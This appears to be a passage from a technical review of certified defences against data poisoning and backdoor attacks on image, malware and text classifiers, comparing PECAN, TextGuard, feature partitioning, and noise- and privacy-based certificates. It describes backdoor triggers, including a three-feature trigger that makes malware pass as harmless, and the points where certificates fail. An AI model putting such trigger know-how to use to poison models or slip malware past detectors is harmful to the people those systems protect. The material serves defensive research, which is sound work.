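The other attack, XBA, targets malware detectors. The attacker works out which features a detector relies on most and sets them to chosen values in a few harmless training files. The detector learns to treat those values as evidence that a file is harmless, and the attacker then gives malware the same values. In the main experiment, the attacker modified 600 of the 600,000 training files and the trigger used three features.

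PECAN reduced the average success rate of BadNets from 90.24% to 0.67%, and that of XBA from 66.37% to 2.19%. (The detailed results give 67.16% as the starting figure for XBA.) But abstentions do not count as successes for the attacker, and PECAN abstained often. The table gives the results on inputs with triggers, and its last column shows how often each defence was wrong when it answered.

| Attack and data | Defence | Attack success | Correct | Abstained | Wrong when answering |
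|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 subset | None | 95.5% | 4.5% | – | 96% |
| | Partition voting alone | 6.2% | 24.6% | 69.2% | 20% |
| | PatchGuard++ alone | 1.6% | 0.3% | 98.1% | 85% |
| | PECAN | 0.9% | 22.9% | 77.3% | 4% |
| BadNets, MNIST | None | 84.9% | 15.1% | – | 85% |
| | Partition voting alone | 0.5% | 80.9% | 18.6% | 0.6% |
| | PatchGuard++ alone | 0.8% | 4.8% | 94.5% | 14% |
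| | PECAN | 0.5% | 80.9% | 18.6% | 0.6% |
| XBA, EMBER | None | 67.2% | 32.8% | – | 67% |
| | Partition voting alone | 33.9% | 41.9% | 24.2% | 45% |
| | CROWN-IBP alone | 6.6% | 28.9% | 64.5% | 19% |
| | PECAN | 2.2% | 29.5% | 68.4% | 7% |

(The published figures for PECAN on the CIFAR-10 subset add up to 101%.)

Abstention is common because the ensemble abstains whenever its radius is too small for the assumed amount of poisoning. In the malware experiment, the attacker modified 600 files, which count as 1,200 changes. At least 2,700 of the 3,000 sub-models, or 90%, must vote for the same class and have a proof of stability for the radius to reach 1,200. PECAN also abstained on 56% of clean files and classified only 42% of them correctly, compared with 98% for an undefended network.

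Much of the drop in attack success comes from these abstentions. When Zhang and colleagues made the ensemble answer every time, XBA succeeded on 25.47% of the malware, slightly below the 28.74% for the best uncertified defence they tested, a filter called Isolation Forest. The filter discarded 73,961 training files and caught 146 of the 600 poisoned ones. Forced answers come without a certificate, but they were correct for 89% of the clean files.

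### How each half fares alone

Voting over partitions can stop a backdoor attack by itself if the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data, as Wang and Feizi point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). That condition seems to have held for the small patches on MNIST. It is much less plausible for XBA, whose trigger consists of features that a detector already relies on, and partition voting let through a third of the malware in that attack. A weaker version with a one-feature trigger succeeded more often against voting alone (25.15%) than against no defence (15.75%). Some of these failures are probably ordinary mistakes, because each sub-model trained on only 200 files and the same ensemble also misclassified 14% of clean files.

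CROWN-IBP alone has the opposite weakness. It certifies a single network trained on all the data, including the poisoned files. When it certifies an answer for a malware file with a trigger, it proves that this network would give the same answer without the trigger. If that answer is wrong, the network also misclassifies the original file. The proof can't rule out that poisoning caused the mistake, because it applies only to the network as trained.

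PatchGuard++ alone abstained on almost every image with a trigger. On the CIFAR-10 subset, most of the few answers it gave were wrong.

The BadNets results for PECAN are weaker evidence than they appear because Zhang and colleagues set the PatchGuard++ threshold to the value that gave the largest gap between accuracy and attack success. A defender who has never seen the attack could not choose the threshold this way. On MNIST this value was 1. Since no confidence exceeds 1, PatchGuard++ never raises an alert at that setting, no sub-model abstains, and PECAN becomes identical to Deep Partition Aggregation. The two MNIST rows therefore match, and checking for triggers did not contribute to the low attack success rate there.

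The absence of an alert is also not a proof. Xiang and Mittal's guarantee requires every masked answer to have a confidence above the threshold, which is impossible at a threshold of 1. The BadNets figures therefore measure PECAN's performance against particular patches and do not certify it against all patches. The check did help on the CIFAR-10 subset, where the threshold was 0.99. Attack success fell from 6.2% to 0.9%, while abstentions rose from 69% to 77%. The XBA experiment used CROWN-IBP, so its certificates do cover every trigger of up to three features.

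### Abstention as a target, and limits of scale

An attacker who cannot force a wrong answer may try to make the model abstain instead. On the CIFAR-10 subset, PECAN abstained on 24% of clean images but on 77% of images with the patch. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes backdoors that, unlike BadNets, are designed to cause abstentions. Their triggers make certification fail, and existing backdoor defences did not fully restore it. In one MNIST experiment, pruning 75% of the neurons in the targeted part of the network raised certified robustness on triggered inputs to only 38.0%, compared with 90.8% on ordinary inputs.

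Zhang and colleagues suggest passing inputs on which the defence abstains to a person or a backup system. This is reasonable if abstentions are rare, but a malware scanner that abstains on more than half of clean files would leave people with a huge number to check.

Splitting the data into many parts is also impractical in some security applications, because defenders often have few malicious samples (*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, 2024). EMBER is large enough to give 200 files to each of 3,000 sub-models, but a smaller collection would not be.

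The proofs also limit the size of the networks. With CROWN-IBP, PECAN works only with simple networks. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a stronger verification method would take 42 minutes to certify one small photograph with 100 networks of a common modern design. PatchGuard++ handles larger networks, but it covers only patches and gives the weaker guarantee.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) adds random noise to the test input, which avoids having to verify each network. Its certificate treats every sub-model that poisoning could reach as compromised and uses the noise to limit the trigger's effect on the rest. Another way to avoid verification is to hide most of the input from each sub-model, so that a small trigger can reach only a few of them.

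## What if each sub-model sees only some of the features?

If a defender splits the training examples among sub-models, an attacker who poisons a tenth of the examples can reach every sub-model. The defender can avoid this by splitting the content of each example instead. If each sub-model receives a separate set of words from every text, or pixels from every image, a one-word or one-pixel trigger reaches only one sub-model in both training and testing, even if the attacker adds it to every training example. A single limit on the trigger's size therefore covers both the poisoning and the test input, and the defender does not have to verify any network.

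### Dividing a text by its words

*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to text classifiers, such as those that label film reviews as positive or negative. The defender chooses the number of groups, m, and uses a hash function to assign each word to one of them. The word "charm" always goes into the same group, whatever the text and wherever it appears.

Next, the defender sorts the words within each group by a fixed dictionary number, which removes their original order. This helps because some attackers use a sentence structure as the trigger, such as the opening clause "When it comes to this film". After sorting, rearranging a text doesn't change any group, so only the words that the attacker adds can have an effect.

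Each training text becomes m fragments, each with the label of the whole text. One sub-model trains on all the fragments from group 1, another on all those from group 2, and so on. At test time, the defender splits the input in the same way, each sub-model classifies the fragment from its group, and the class with the most votes is the final prediction.

Suppose the trigger is the nonsense word "cf" and the hash puts it in group 1. The fragments in the other groups stay the same no matter how many training texts the attacker inserts "cf" into.

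### One vote per trigger word

The size of a trigger is the number of different words the attacker uses across all the poisoned texts and the test input. Each word belongs to one group, so a trigger of s words can change at most s votes. The certified radius is therefore half the gap in votes, computed as in Deep Partition Aggregation, but it is measured in trigger words instead of inserted or deleted examples.

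For example, seven sub-models might split six to one in favour of "negative". Two trigger words can switch two votes, and "negative" still wins four to three. A third word could reverse the result, so the radius is 2. It stays 2 whether the attacker puts those words in 1% of the training texts or in all of them. As with PECAN, the defender can compute the radius from the suspect data.

With seven groups, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 3. One known attack inserts the sentence "I watch this 3D movie", which has five different words. If each word falls into a different group, a certificate requires at least 11 groups. Another attack inserts one nonsense word into each text but picks it from a list of four, so its trigger size is 4.

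The proof also assumes that the attacker only inserts trigger words and reorders the rest. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who paraphrases texts with a language model may also delete words, which the certificate does not cover.

### Why wrong labels remain in the reference model

Attackers who insert a trigger often change the label too. The trigger word stays in its own group, but every fragment of the text carries the wrong label, so all the sub-models train on some wrong labels. The certificate therefore cannot guarantee the answer that clean data would have produced.

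Pei and colleagues instead compare the attacked ensemble with a reference ensemble whose training data contain the attacker's wrong labels but not the trigger words. The guarantee is A(D′, x′) = A(D₀, x), where D₀ is the reference ensemble's training data. If the attacker doesn't change any labels, D₀ is the clean dataset and the full guarantee holds.

The guarantee holds at any poisoning rate, but more wrong labels make the reference ensemble less accurate. Pei and colleagues measured this on HSOL, a collection of 5,823 training texts labelled as normal or toxic. With seven groups, the certified accuracy was as follows:

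| Attack on the training texts | No trigger | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels unchanged, any poisoning rate | 82.9% | 64.2% | 40.0% | 15.3% |
| 10% relabelled | 76.1% | 56.2% | 32.2% | 12.3% |
| 20% relabelled | 51.5% | 35.4% | 21.4% | 8.2% |
| 30% relabelled | 39.0% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 3.5% |

An undefended classifier was right on less than 0.1% of inputs with a one-word trigger at all three rates of relabelling. But its accuracy on inputs without a trigger stayed above 95% even when the attacker had relabelled 30% of the texts, probably because it could learn to connect the wrong labels with the trigger word. Most of TextGuard's sub-models never receive that word, so the wrong labels act as ordinary errors in their training data.

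For these figures, Pei and colleagues chose the texts to relabel at random. They argue that the defence works equally well however the attacker selects the texts. That is true if the labels stay unchanged, but an attacker who relabels texts could pick the ones that do the most harm to the reference ensemble. The last three rows may therefore overstate how well the defence works against a careful attacker.

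### Certifying a whole test set together

As with bagging, a collective measure can certify more than the separate radii do, because one trigger corrupts the same groups for every text.

Suppose three sub-models classify three texts, and each misclassifies a different one. Every text then has two correct votes and one wrong vote, so no prediction can be certified on its own against even one trigger word. But a one-word trigger can corrupt only one sub-model. That sub-model was already wrong about one of the texts, so the vote on that text remains two to one. The attacker can therefore change at most two of the three predictions, and certifying the predictions together gives a certified accuracy of one third instead of zero.

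Pei and colleagues call this joint certification. Their algorithm tries every possible choice of corrupted groups, counts the correct predictions guaranteed to survive each one, and returns the lowest count. With seven groups there are only 21 choices for two trigger words and 35 for three, so the search is quick. On HSOL with unchanged labels, joint certification raised certified accuracy from 61.4% to 64.2% for one trigger word, from 33.3% to 40.0% for two, and from 10.8% to 15.3% for three. The TextGuard figures in the table above include this gain.

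### Comparison with dividing the examples

Pei and colleagues also compared TextGuard with Deep Partition Aggregation and bagging on HSOL, on film reviews (SST-2) and on news articles in four topics (AG's News). The trigger was a single word, the attacker changed labels, and TextGuard used three groups. The table shows certified accuracy:

| Poisoned texts | Defence | SST-2 | HSOL | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
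| 1% | Deep Partition Aggregation | 0% | 12.4% | 0% |
| | Bagging | 0% | 5.2% | 0% |
| | TextGuard | 39.0% | 62.3% | 75.9% |
| 10% | Deep Partition Aggregation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Bagging | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | TextGuard | 36.2% | 60.1% | 75.0% |

On HSOL, 1% of the training texts is 58, so Deep Partition Aggregation needs more than 116 parts to certify anything. Pei and colleagues used 200, which left about 29 texts for each sub-model. TextGuard's three sub-models each trained on a fragment of every text. Training them took 1.9 minutes, compared with 12.8 minutes for Deep Partition Aggregation and 1.5 hours for bagging.

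The comparison favours TextGuard because its certificate limits the attacker to one trigger word, while the other two allow arbitrary changes to the poisoned texts. If an attacker hid a long trigger in a few examples, dividing the examples would work better, although it still wouldn't limit the trigger's effect on clean sub-models. The result on SST-2 is also weak in absolute terms, because a classifier that always gave the same answer would be right half the time on a balanced test set with two classes, whatever the trigger.

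Using more groups makes it possible to certify against longer triggers, with three groups covering one word, five covering two and seven covering three. More groups do not necessarily help against short triggers. On HSOL with 10% poisoning, certified accuracy against one-word triggers was 60.1% with three groups, 54% with five and 56.2% with seven. Pei and colleagues could also use nine groups on AG's News, which has longer texts and far more of them.

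### Dividing pixels and table columns

*Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2024) introduces Feature Partition Aggregation, which divides the features of images and numerical tables among the sub-models. (An ℓ0 attack changes a limited number of features by any amount.) In a table with one row per example and one column per feature, this method splits the columns, whereas Deep Partition Aggregation splits the rows. Each sub-model trains on its own columns for all the examples, and the radius is again half the gap in votes.

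The radius counts the columns that the attacker changes in the training data, the test input or both. Each column counts once, however many training examples it is changed in. The same certificate therefore covers evasion, poisoning and backdoor attacks. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a sensor network where each sensor supplies one feature. An attacker who controls one sensor can alter every record, which would defeat any defence that assumes a limit on the number of poisoned examples.

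The method was tested on two image datasets and two tabular datasets. For the tabular datasets, one of temperatures and one of house prices, a prediction counted as correct if it was within 3°C of the true temperature or within 15% of the true price, respectively.

| Data | Features | Sub-models | Accuracy | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 pixels | 115 | 62.4% | 13 |
| MNIST | 784 pixels | 60 | 87.2% | 12 |
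| Weather | 128 columns | 21 | 76.1% | 4 |
| House prices | 352 columns | 21 | 65.5% | 3 |

Randomized ablation, the best earlier defence against this type of attack, had median radii of 10, 10, 1 and 1. It classifies many copies of the input, each with most features hidden at random, and protects only against changes to the test input. It also needs up to 100,000 runs of its network to certify one prediction, while Feature Partition Aggregation runs each sub-model once.

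Hammoudeh and Lowd used 180 sub-models to certify 41.0% of CIFAR-10 predictions against changes to any 25 pixel positions. An attacker could therefore alter 1.25 million pixels across the 50,000 training images without changing those predictions. Defences designed only for patches certify up to 60% of test images against a 5×5 square, but they assume clean training data.

### Patches that move between images

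Zhang and colleagues object that Feature Partition Aggregation cannot handle backdoors whose patch appears in different places in different images. This depends on where the patch moves, but it is true of Qiao and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10. A 3×3 patch that stays in one place covers only nine pixel positions. Their attack puts the patch at a random place on each of about 500 images, and together these patches cover nearly all of the 1,024 positions. Every sub-model may then have trained on part of the trigger, so no certificate is possible.

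If the patch is in the same place in every poisoned training image but elsewhere in a test image, at most 18 pixel positions count against the radius, nine from training and nine from the test image. Each test image has its own certificate and its own count, so moving the patch between test images does not add to the count. If the attacker leaves the training data alone, the certificate covers a patch anywhere in the test image.

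TextGuard avoids the problem by grouping words by identity, so a trigger word stays in the same group wherever it appears in the text. Pei and colleagues point out that grouping words by position would lose this guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Feature Partition Aggregation against BadNets patches, and it abstained on every image, with or without a patch. They attribute this to the large patches. They used 256 sub-models for photographs, giving each sub-model 4 pixels, and 56 for digits, giving each 14. They conclude that the sub-models' predictions were merely guesses.

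The small number of pixels each sub-model sees may not be the whole explanation. In the longer version of *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Hammoudeh and Lowd report that an ensemble of 250 sub-models with about four pixels each classified 53.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and certified 15.6% of them against changes to 65 positions, one more than an 8×8 patch covers.

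The choice of pixels may have mattered more. Hammoudeh and Lowd space each sub-model's pixels evenly, so with 250 sub-models, each gets every 250th pixel. They warn that this works badly when the number of sub-models is a multiple of the image width, because all of a sub-model's pixels then come from a single column. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide and MNIST images are 28, so 256 is a multiple of the CIFAR-10 width and 56 is a multiple of the MNIST width. If Zhang and colleagues used the same spacing, they tested the method in one of its worst settings.

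On malware, Feature Partition Aggregation did better than PECAN. The attacker changed the same three features in every poisoned file and left the labels alone, which is the type of attack the certificate covers. The attack success rate was 0.72%, compared with 2.19% for PECAN, and the method classified 76.4% of clean files correctly, compared with 42.4% for PECAN.

Zhang and colleagues' other objections concern changed labels and inserted or deleted examples, and Hammoudeh and Lowd's main guarantee covers neither. Every sub-model trains on all the labels, so in the worst case a single wrong label could change every vote. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the original BadNets attack, which relabels the images it poisons.

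The longer version offers two remedies for changed labels. The defender can divide the examples as well as the features, so that each label reaches only one sub-model, but each sub-model then has only a small part of an already reduced dataset. The defender can instead divide only the labels and let each sub-model learn from the other examples without their labels. The radius then limits the total number of changed features and labels. In either case, the rule that assigns examples to sub-models must not depend on anything the attacker can change, or a relabelled example could move and affect two votes. Hammoudeh and Lowd leave open which remedy gives larger certificates.

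### The cost of seeing only a fragment

Splitting the features costs accuracy, because each sub-model has less to go on. Hammoudeh and Lowd measured this on CIFAR-10:

| Sub-models | Pixels per sub-model | Accuracy | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 95.4% | – |
| 5 | about 205 | 91.8% | 2 |
| 25 | about 41 | 78.6% | 8 |
| 55 | about 19 | 70.3% | 11 |
| 115 | about 9 | 62.4% | 13 |
| 250 | about 4 | 53.5% | 5 |

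The ensembles in this table use the run-off vote described earlier, which explains the slightly higher accuracy for 250 sub-models. Up to 115 sub-models, the defender gives up accuracy for a larger radius. Beyond that, both fall, because weaker sub-models agree less often. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a few evenly spaced ones still give a rough picture, which limits the loss. Even spacing raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points compared with dividing the pixels at random.

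Table columns do not have this redundancy. A single model trained on all the columns was right on 92.6% of the weather data and 88.1% of the house prices, while the ensembles with the largest median radii were right on 76.1% and 65.5%. If the price of a house depends on its size and location together, a sub-model given only one of them cannot learn how they combine to affect the price.

Letting the sub-models share features recovers little. On CIFAR-10, overlapping sets of pixels improved on a random division by up to 3.5 points with 25 sub-models, but by only 0.6 with 115. Evenly spaced pixels without overlap usually did better.

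Texts lose even more, since they are short and depend on word order. The average HSOL text has 14 words, so each of seven sub-models sees about two of them. Pei and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier on SST-2 using only word counts. Its accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 91.8% for a language model given the full sentences, and it labelled "not a bad journey at all" as negative. TextGuard's certified sub-models also ignore word order, and "not" and "bad" may end up in different groups. Pei and colleagues built variants that preserve word order, but these have no certificate. They expect TextGuard to be less effective for tasks such as question answering, where context is essential.

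## What do random noise and bounds on training add?

Dividing the pixels among sub-models doesn't help against a faint pattern that shifts every pixel slightly, because the pattern reaches every sub-model. Random noise works better against this kind of trigger because strong noise drowns out a weak pattern. Randomized smoothing turns this into a proof by classifying many noisy copies of an input and returning the most frequent answer. The defender doesn't have to verify the network, so the method works with networks of any size. It also extends to noise in the training data, but then the defender has to train a new model on each noisy copy of the data.

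### Noise on one test input

Suppose a network answers "cat" on 95% of the noisy copies of a photograph. If an attacker adds a trigger, some noisy copies become more likely and others less likely. The defender doesn't know which copies the network calls "cat", so the proof has to assume the worst. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2022), in *BagFlip*, illustrate this with four groups of noisy copies:

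| Group | Probability without the trigger | Probability with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% |
| B | 40% | 40% |
| C | 10% | 10% |
| D | 10% | 40% |

In the worst case, the "cat" answers are concentrated in the groups that the trigger makes rarer. They fill groups A, B and C, which have a combined probability of 90% without the trigger, and half of group D. With the trigger, the same answers have a probability of 10 + 40 + 10 + 20 = 80%, so with two classes "cat" still wins, regardless of the network's internal structure. This argument applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from hypothesis testing.

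The usual choice for images is Gaussian noise, in which every pixel receives an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The size d of a trigger is then the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The trigger moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the distance d, and the worst possible network is one that answers "cat" on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to that move. If the share of "cat" answers was p, it remains at least

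Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With two classes, the answer is safe as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). For p = 90%, this limit is 1.28σ. A trigger of size σ can lower the share from 90% to 61%, but no further.

This measure of size favours faint triggers. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a white 3×3 patch on a black background has size 3. So does a pattern that shifts each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.11. To certify against either at p = 90%, the defender needs a σ of about 2.3, which is more than twice the range from black to white. Few networks could recognise images through that much noise.

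### Noise on the whole training set

To cover poisoning as well, the defender treats the training data and the test input as one long input and adds noise to both. The share p is now the probability that a model trained on a noisy copy of the data classifies a noisy copy of the photograph as "cat".

RAB, a defence by Weber, Xu and colleagues (2023), adds Gaussian noise to every training image. Its guarantee holds if the total distance that the attacker moves the training set is within a limit, so the attacker may change a few images a lot or all of them very slightly. If the attacker changes m images by ε each, the total distance is ε√m. A trigger of size ε in the test image raises the total to ε√(m + 1).

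A few poisoned images are enough to reach that limit. Even if 99.9% of the models agree, the certificate covers a distance of only 3.09σ. With σ = 1 and changes of size 1, this allows eight poisoned images. Researchers often run these tests on a two-class dataset of handwritten 1s and 7s, which has 13,007 training images, so eight is about 0.06% of them.

RAB uses the same noise level for every image, although some images tolerate much more noise than others before a network misclassifies them. Cert-SSBD (Ting Qiao and colleagues, 2025) searches for a suitable noise level for each image, then trains several models on data with this noise and combines their predictions. The standard proof no longer applies, because it assumes that the noise level stays the same when the attacker changes the image. Cert-SSBD therefore stores the regions it has already certified and adjusts new ones to fit with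 them. Choosing the noise level for each image may make better use of the noise, but the method still requires training several models.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena et al., 2026) states that neither RAB nor Cert-SSBD uses a definition of robustness that covers joint changes to the training data and the test input. The comparisons below apply that stricter definition to RAB.

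### Random subsets and random flips

BagFlip adds noise to small random samples of the training set instead of the whole set. For each model, the defender draws k training examples at random, with replacement, and changes each of their features to another value with a fixed probability. The defender can randomise the labels in the same way, and the test input receives the same feature noise. Zhang and colleagues trained 1,000 models for each setting, which took about 16 hours on one graphics card for MNIST.

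As in bagging, many of the samples contain no poisoned examples, and the flips partly hide the poison in the rest. For example, if an attacker changes one pixel in a black-and-white image and the flip probability is 20%, that pixel keeps the attacker's value 80% of the time and returns to its original value 20% of the time. The model therefore cannot reliably distinguish the poisoned image from the clean one.

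The proof works like the table of four groups, but the number of possible noisy datasets is astronomical. BagFlip sorts them by how many poisoned examples they contain and by how much closer they are to the poisoned data than to the clean data. Within each group, the attack changes every probability by the same factor, and the number of groups is small enough to compute. On MNIST, the calculation took two hours on one processor core with a slight approximation and 85 hours without it. (The eight hours mentioned earlier come from the later comparison with PECAN.)

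Zhang and colleagues compared BagFlip with RAB on two-class tasks, against an attacker who can change one feature in each poisoned image and one in the test image. The version of BagFlip in this table changes each feature with a probability of 30%:

| Data | Defence | Accuracy | Certified, trigger alone | Certified, some poisoning | Certified, twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 1 | RAB | 100% | 74.4% | 0% | 0% |
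| | BagFlip | 99.5% | 98.0% | 95.8% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10, aeroplane or bird | RAB | 73.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | BagFlip | 71.7% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 29.2% |

"Some poisoning" means 1.5% of the training images for the digits and 0.1% for the photographs. The result for digits is strong, although 0 and 1 are among the easiest digits to tell apart. The result for photographs is weak, since a classifier that always gave the same answer would be right about half the time. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset and on EMBER, BagFlip's certified radius against backdoors was almost zero.

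An earlier defence, FeatFlip, flips features without sampling the data first. Its calculations depend on the size of the whole training set and would have needed about 8,000 terabytes of memory for MNIST. The FeatFlip paper tested it on 100 training images of 1s and 7s, where it certified 36% of predictions against a trigger alone, compared with 81% for BagFlip.

The flips help only against small changes. In a test on MNIST without triggers, where the attacker could change one pixel per image in 1% of the training images, plain bagging certified nothing and BagFlip certified 46.2%. Without an attack, BagFlip's accuracy was 90.7%, compared with 94.5% for bagging. Once the attacker could change eight pixels per image, plain bagging did better, because the flips then reduced accuracy without hiding the poison.

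### A region of attacks instead of a radius

BagFlip's proof applies to one kind of noise and one kind of attacker, and changing either requires a new derivation. Rose and Oprea replace these separate derivations with a general method. They keep the four earlier limits on the attacker, which cover the number of poisoned examples, the changes to their features, the changes to their labels, and the trigger. The defender samples the data and can add noise to the features, the labels and the test input.

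The method relies on f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. The simplest is the total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one event. If 96% of the models predict "cat", and the attack can change the distribution of noisy data by a total variation of at most 0.4, at least 56% still predict "cat". The defender therefore needs only an upper limit on the divergence an attack can cause.

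For samples of k examples with Gaussian noise, Rose and Oprea calculate this limit, τ, as follows. Let P(s) be the probability that a sample contains s poisoned examples. Let e be the maximum change to each poisoned example and d the maximum size of the trigger. Then

τ = Σ P(s) × TV(√(s·e² + d²) / σ), with TV(r) = 2Φ(r/2) − 1.

The formula computes the divergence separately for each possible number of poisoned examples in the sample, then takes the weighted average. This average is an upper limit on the actual divergence because it amounts to giving the attacker extra information about which examples the sample contains. To change the type of noise, a defender only has to replace the function TV.

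An invented two-class case shows how the limits trade off. Each model trains on 100 sampled images, σ is 1, and 96% of the models answer "cat". The formula then gives these guarantees:

| Share of images poisoned | Change to each | Trigger size | "Cat" keeps at least | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 1 | 51% | Yes |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 46% | No |
| 1% | 1 | 0.5 | 58% | Yes |
| 2% | 1 | 0.5 | 45% | No |
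| 2% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 64% | Yes |

Rose and Oprea call the set of all certified combinations the robustness region of a prediction. In this example, the prediction withstands 1% poisoning if the trigger is faint but not if it is stronger.

Total variation gives a valid certificate but not the largest one. Rose and Oprea also use hockey-stick divergences, which compare the probability of an event under one distribution with β times its probability under the other, for many values of β. Together, these divergences are enough to derive the largest certificate provable from the vote shares alone, though in practice the averaging step can still make the certificate smaller. Rose and Oprea show that BagFlip's certificates have the same loss, because they hold even for a learner that knows which examples are in its sample. BagFlip's models don't use this knowledge, so they may be more robust than their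 certificates indicate.

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models on each MNIST task and 1,000 on each CIFAR-10 task. On the digits 1 and 7, with a limit of 1 on both the trigger and the change to each poisoned image, their method certified more than 45% of test images against 2% poisoning, while RAB certified almost none beyond 0.5%. The difference comes from the sampling, because at 2% poisoning a sample of 100 images contains about two poisoned ones, while a model trained by RAB receives all 260 poisoned images.

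As with BagFlip's photographs, always giving the same answer would be right about as often, so 45% is not yet a useful level of protection. The triggers are also very small. A size of 1 lets the attacker turn a single pixel from black to white. For CIFAR-10, the limit was 0.5, so an attacker who spread the change evenly over a 3×3 colour patch could move each value by only about a tenth of its range. The bright patches of BadNets far exceed both limits.

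The benefit of adding noise quickly disappears as the allowed change to each image grows. For poisoning without a trigger on MNIST, noise gave much larger certificates than plain bagging when the limit was 1, but nearly the same certificates when it was 2. Label noise helped only on the two-class tasks, since a model cannot learn anything correct from a wrong label, though it can still recognise a digit in a noisy image. For the digits 1 and 7, strong noise on both features and labels extended the certificates to 3.5% of the training data. On the full ten-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, label noise brought no improvement over bagging.

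### Adding up guarantees through privacy profiles

Saxena and colleagues reach a similar general method from differential privacy, the study of how to publish results from a dataset without revealing much about any one record. If a single record has little effect on the result, a single poisoned record has little effect too. A randomised procedure has a privacy guarantee (ε, δ) if the probability of any event with the original data is at most e^ε times its probability with the changed data, plus δ. The privacy profile gives the smallest valid δ for each ε, and contains the same information as the hockey-stick divergences, with β equal to e^ε.

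The advantage of privacy profiles is that existing software can combine them. A defender can work out one profile for the training procedure and another for the noise on the test input, then compute the profile of the whole system, even if the two steps use different kinds of randomness.

One of these combinations is Deep Partition Aggregation with noise on the test input. The randomised procedure picks one of the N sub-models at random and shows it a noisy copy of the input. If the attacker has made R changes to the training data, and δ_b is the profile of the test noise, the combined profile is

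δ_c = R/N + (1 − R/N) × δ_b.

The procedure has at most an R/N chance of picking a sub-model trained on poisoned data, and the proof assumes that such a sub-model answers wrongly. Otherwise the sub-model is clean, and the attacker can affect its answer only through the trigger.

To turn this into a certificate, Saxena and colleagues convert the profile into a trade-off function f. With two classes and a top-class probability of p, f(1 − p) is a lower limit on the probability of the same class after the attack, so the prediction is safe if f(1 − p) is above 0.5. For the combined system,

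f_c(1 − p) = (1 − R/N) × f_b((1 − p) / (1 − R/N)),

where f_b is the trade-off function of the test noise. For Gaussian noise and a trigger of size d, f_b(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − d/σ), which is the same limit as for a single test input.

Suppose there are 100 sub-models, the top class has a probability of 0.9, and the trigger has the size of one noise standard deviation. With R = 10, the calculation runs as follows:

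1. In the worst case, the ten poisoned sub-models always gave the top class before the attack and never do afterwards.
2. They accounted for 0.1 of the 0.9, so the 90 clean sub-models accounted for 0.8. These gave the top class with a probability of 0.8/0.9, or 88.9%.
3. The trigger can lower this to 58.7%.
4. The top class keeps 0.9 × 58.7%, or about 0.53, and the prediction is certified.

With R = 20, the 80 clean sub-models gave the top class with a probability of 87.5%, which the trigger can lower to 56.0%. The total is 0.8 × 56.0%, or about 0.45, so the certificate fails. The largest R that passes is 13, compared with 39 without a trigger, so a trigger of this size removes two thirds of the protection against poisoning.

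The theorem counts a replaced example as one change. But if the defender uses a hash, a replacement can affect two parts, as Rose and Oprea note in deriving the same bound. A certificate for R = 10 then covers only five replacements.

This combination avoids the main computational burden of BagFlip and RAB. The defender trains only N models and can reuse them for every test input, because the training-side noise consists only of picking one of them. Certifying a new input requires running the models on many noisy copies of it, but no further training. Saxena and colleagues used ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers.

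The method also applies to DP-SGD, a standard way of training with differential privacy. At each step, DP-SGD picks a random batch of examples, limits the size of each example's contribution to the update, and adds Gaussian noise to the total. As a result, no poisoned example can move the weights far compared with the noise. The attacker's influence adds up over the steps, so the certificates shrink as training goes on.

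On CIFAR-10, Saxena and colleagues used batches of about 128 images and noise three times the maximum contribution of one image. They note that each step behaves almost like Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 ÷ (128/50,000), or about 1,170 times that contribution. After eight passes through the data, or about 3,125 steps, one changed image has a combined effect of about 0.048 standard deviations. By this rough calculation, with a top-class probability of 0.9 and the same trigger as before, the defender could certify about 16 changed images, slightly more than the 13 for the partition. But estimating that probability for DP-SGD takes many complete training runs, and the noise may lower the probability itself.

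Saxena and colleagues obtained certificates against combined attacks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared an ensemble of 100 sub-models with ten passes of DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, and ensembles of 100 and 130 sub-models with eight passes on MNIST. In each case, the attacker could insert or delete training images and shift the test image by a small distance. In another MNIST experiment, the attacker could instead alter existing training images, and the trigger had a size of 0.2, equal to the noise level. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a trigger of that size can change one pixel by a fifth of its range.

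All the networks were pre-trained on ImageNet, which probably helps a great deal when each of 100 sub-models has only 500 CIFAR-10 images. But the guarantee covers only the later training data. If an attacker had poisoned the pre-training data, every sub-model would start with the same weakness.

Saxena and colleagues also found a mistake in a 2023 certificate for DP-SGD. Its proof assumed that several changed examples together had no more influence than one. They derived a corrected version and obtained larger certificates than the corrected version gives.

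### Bounding the training run itself

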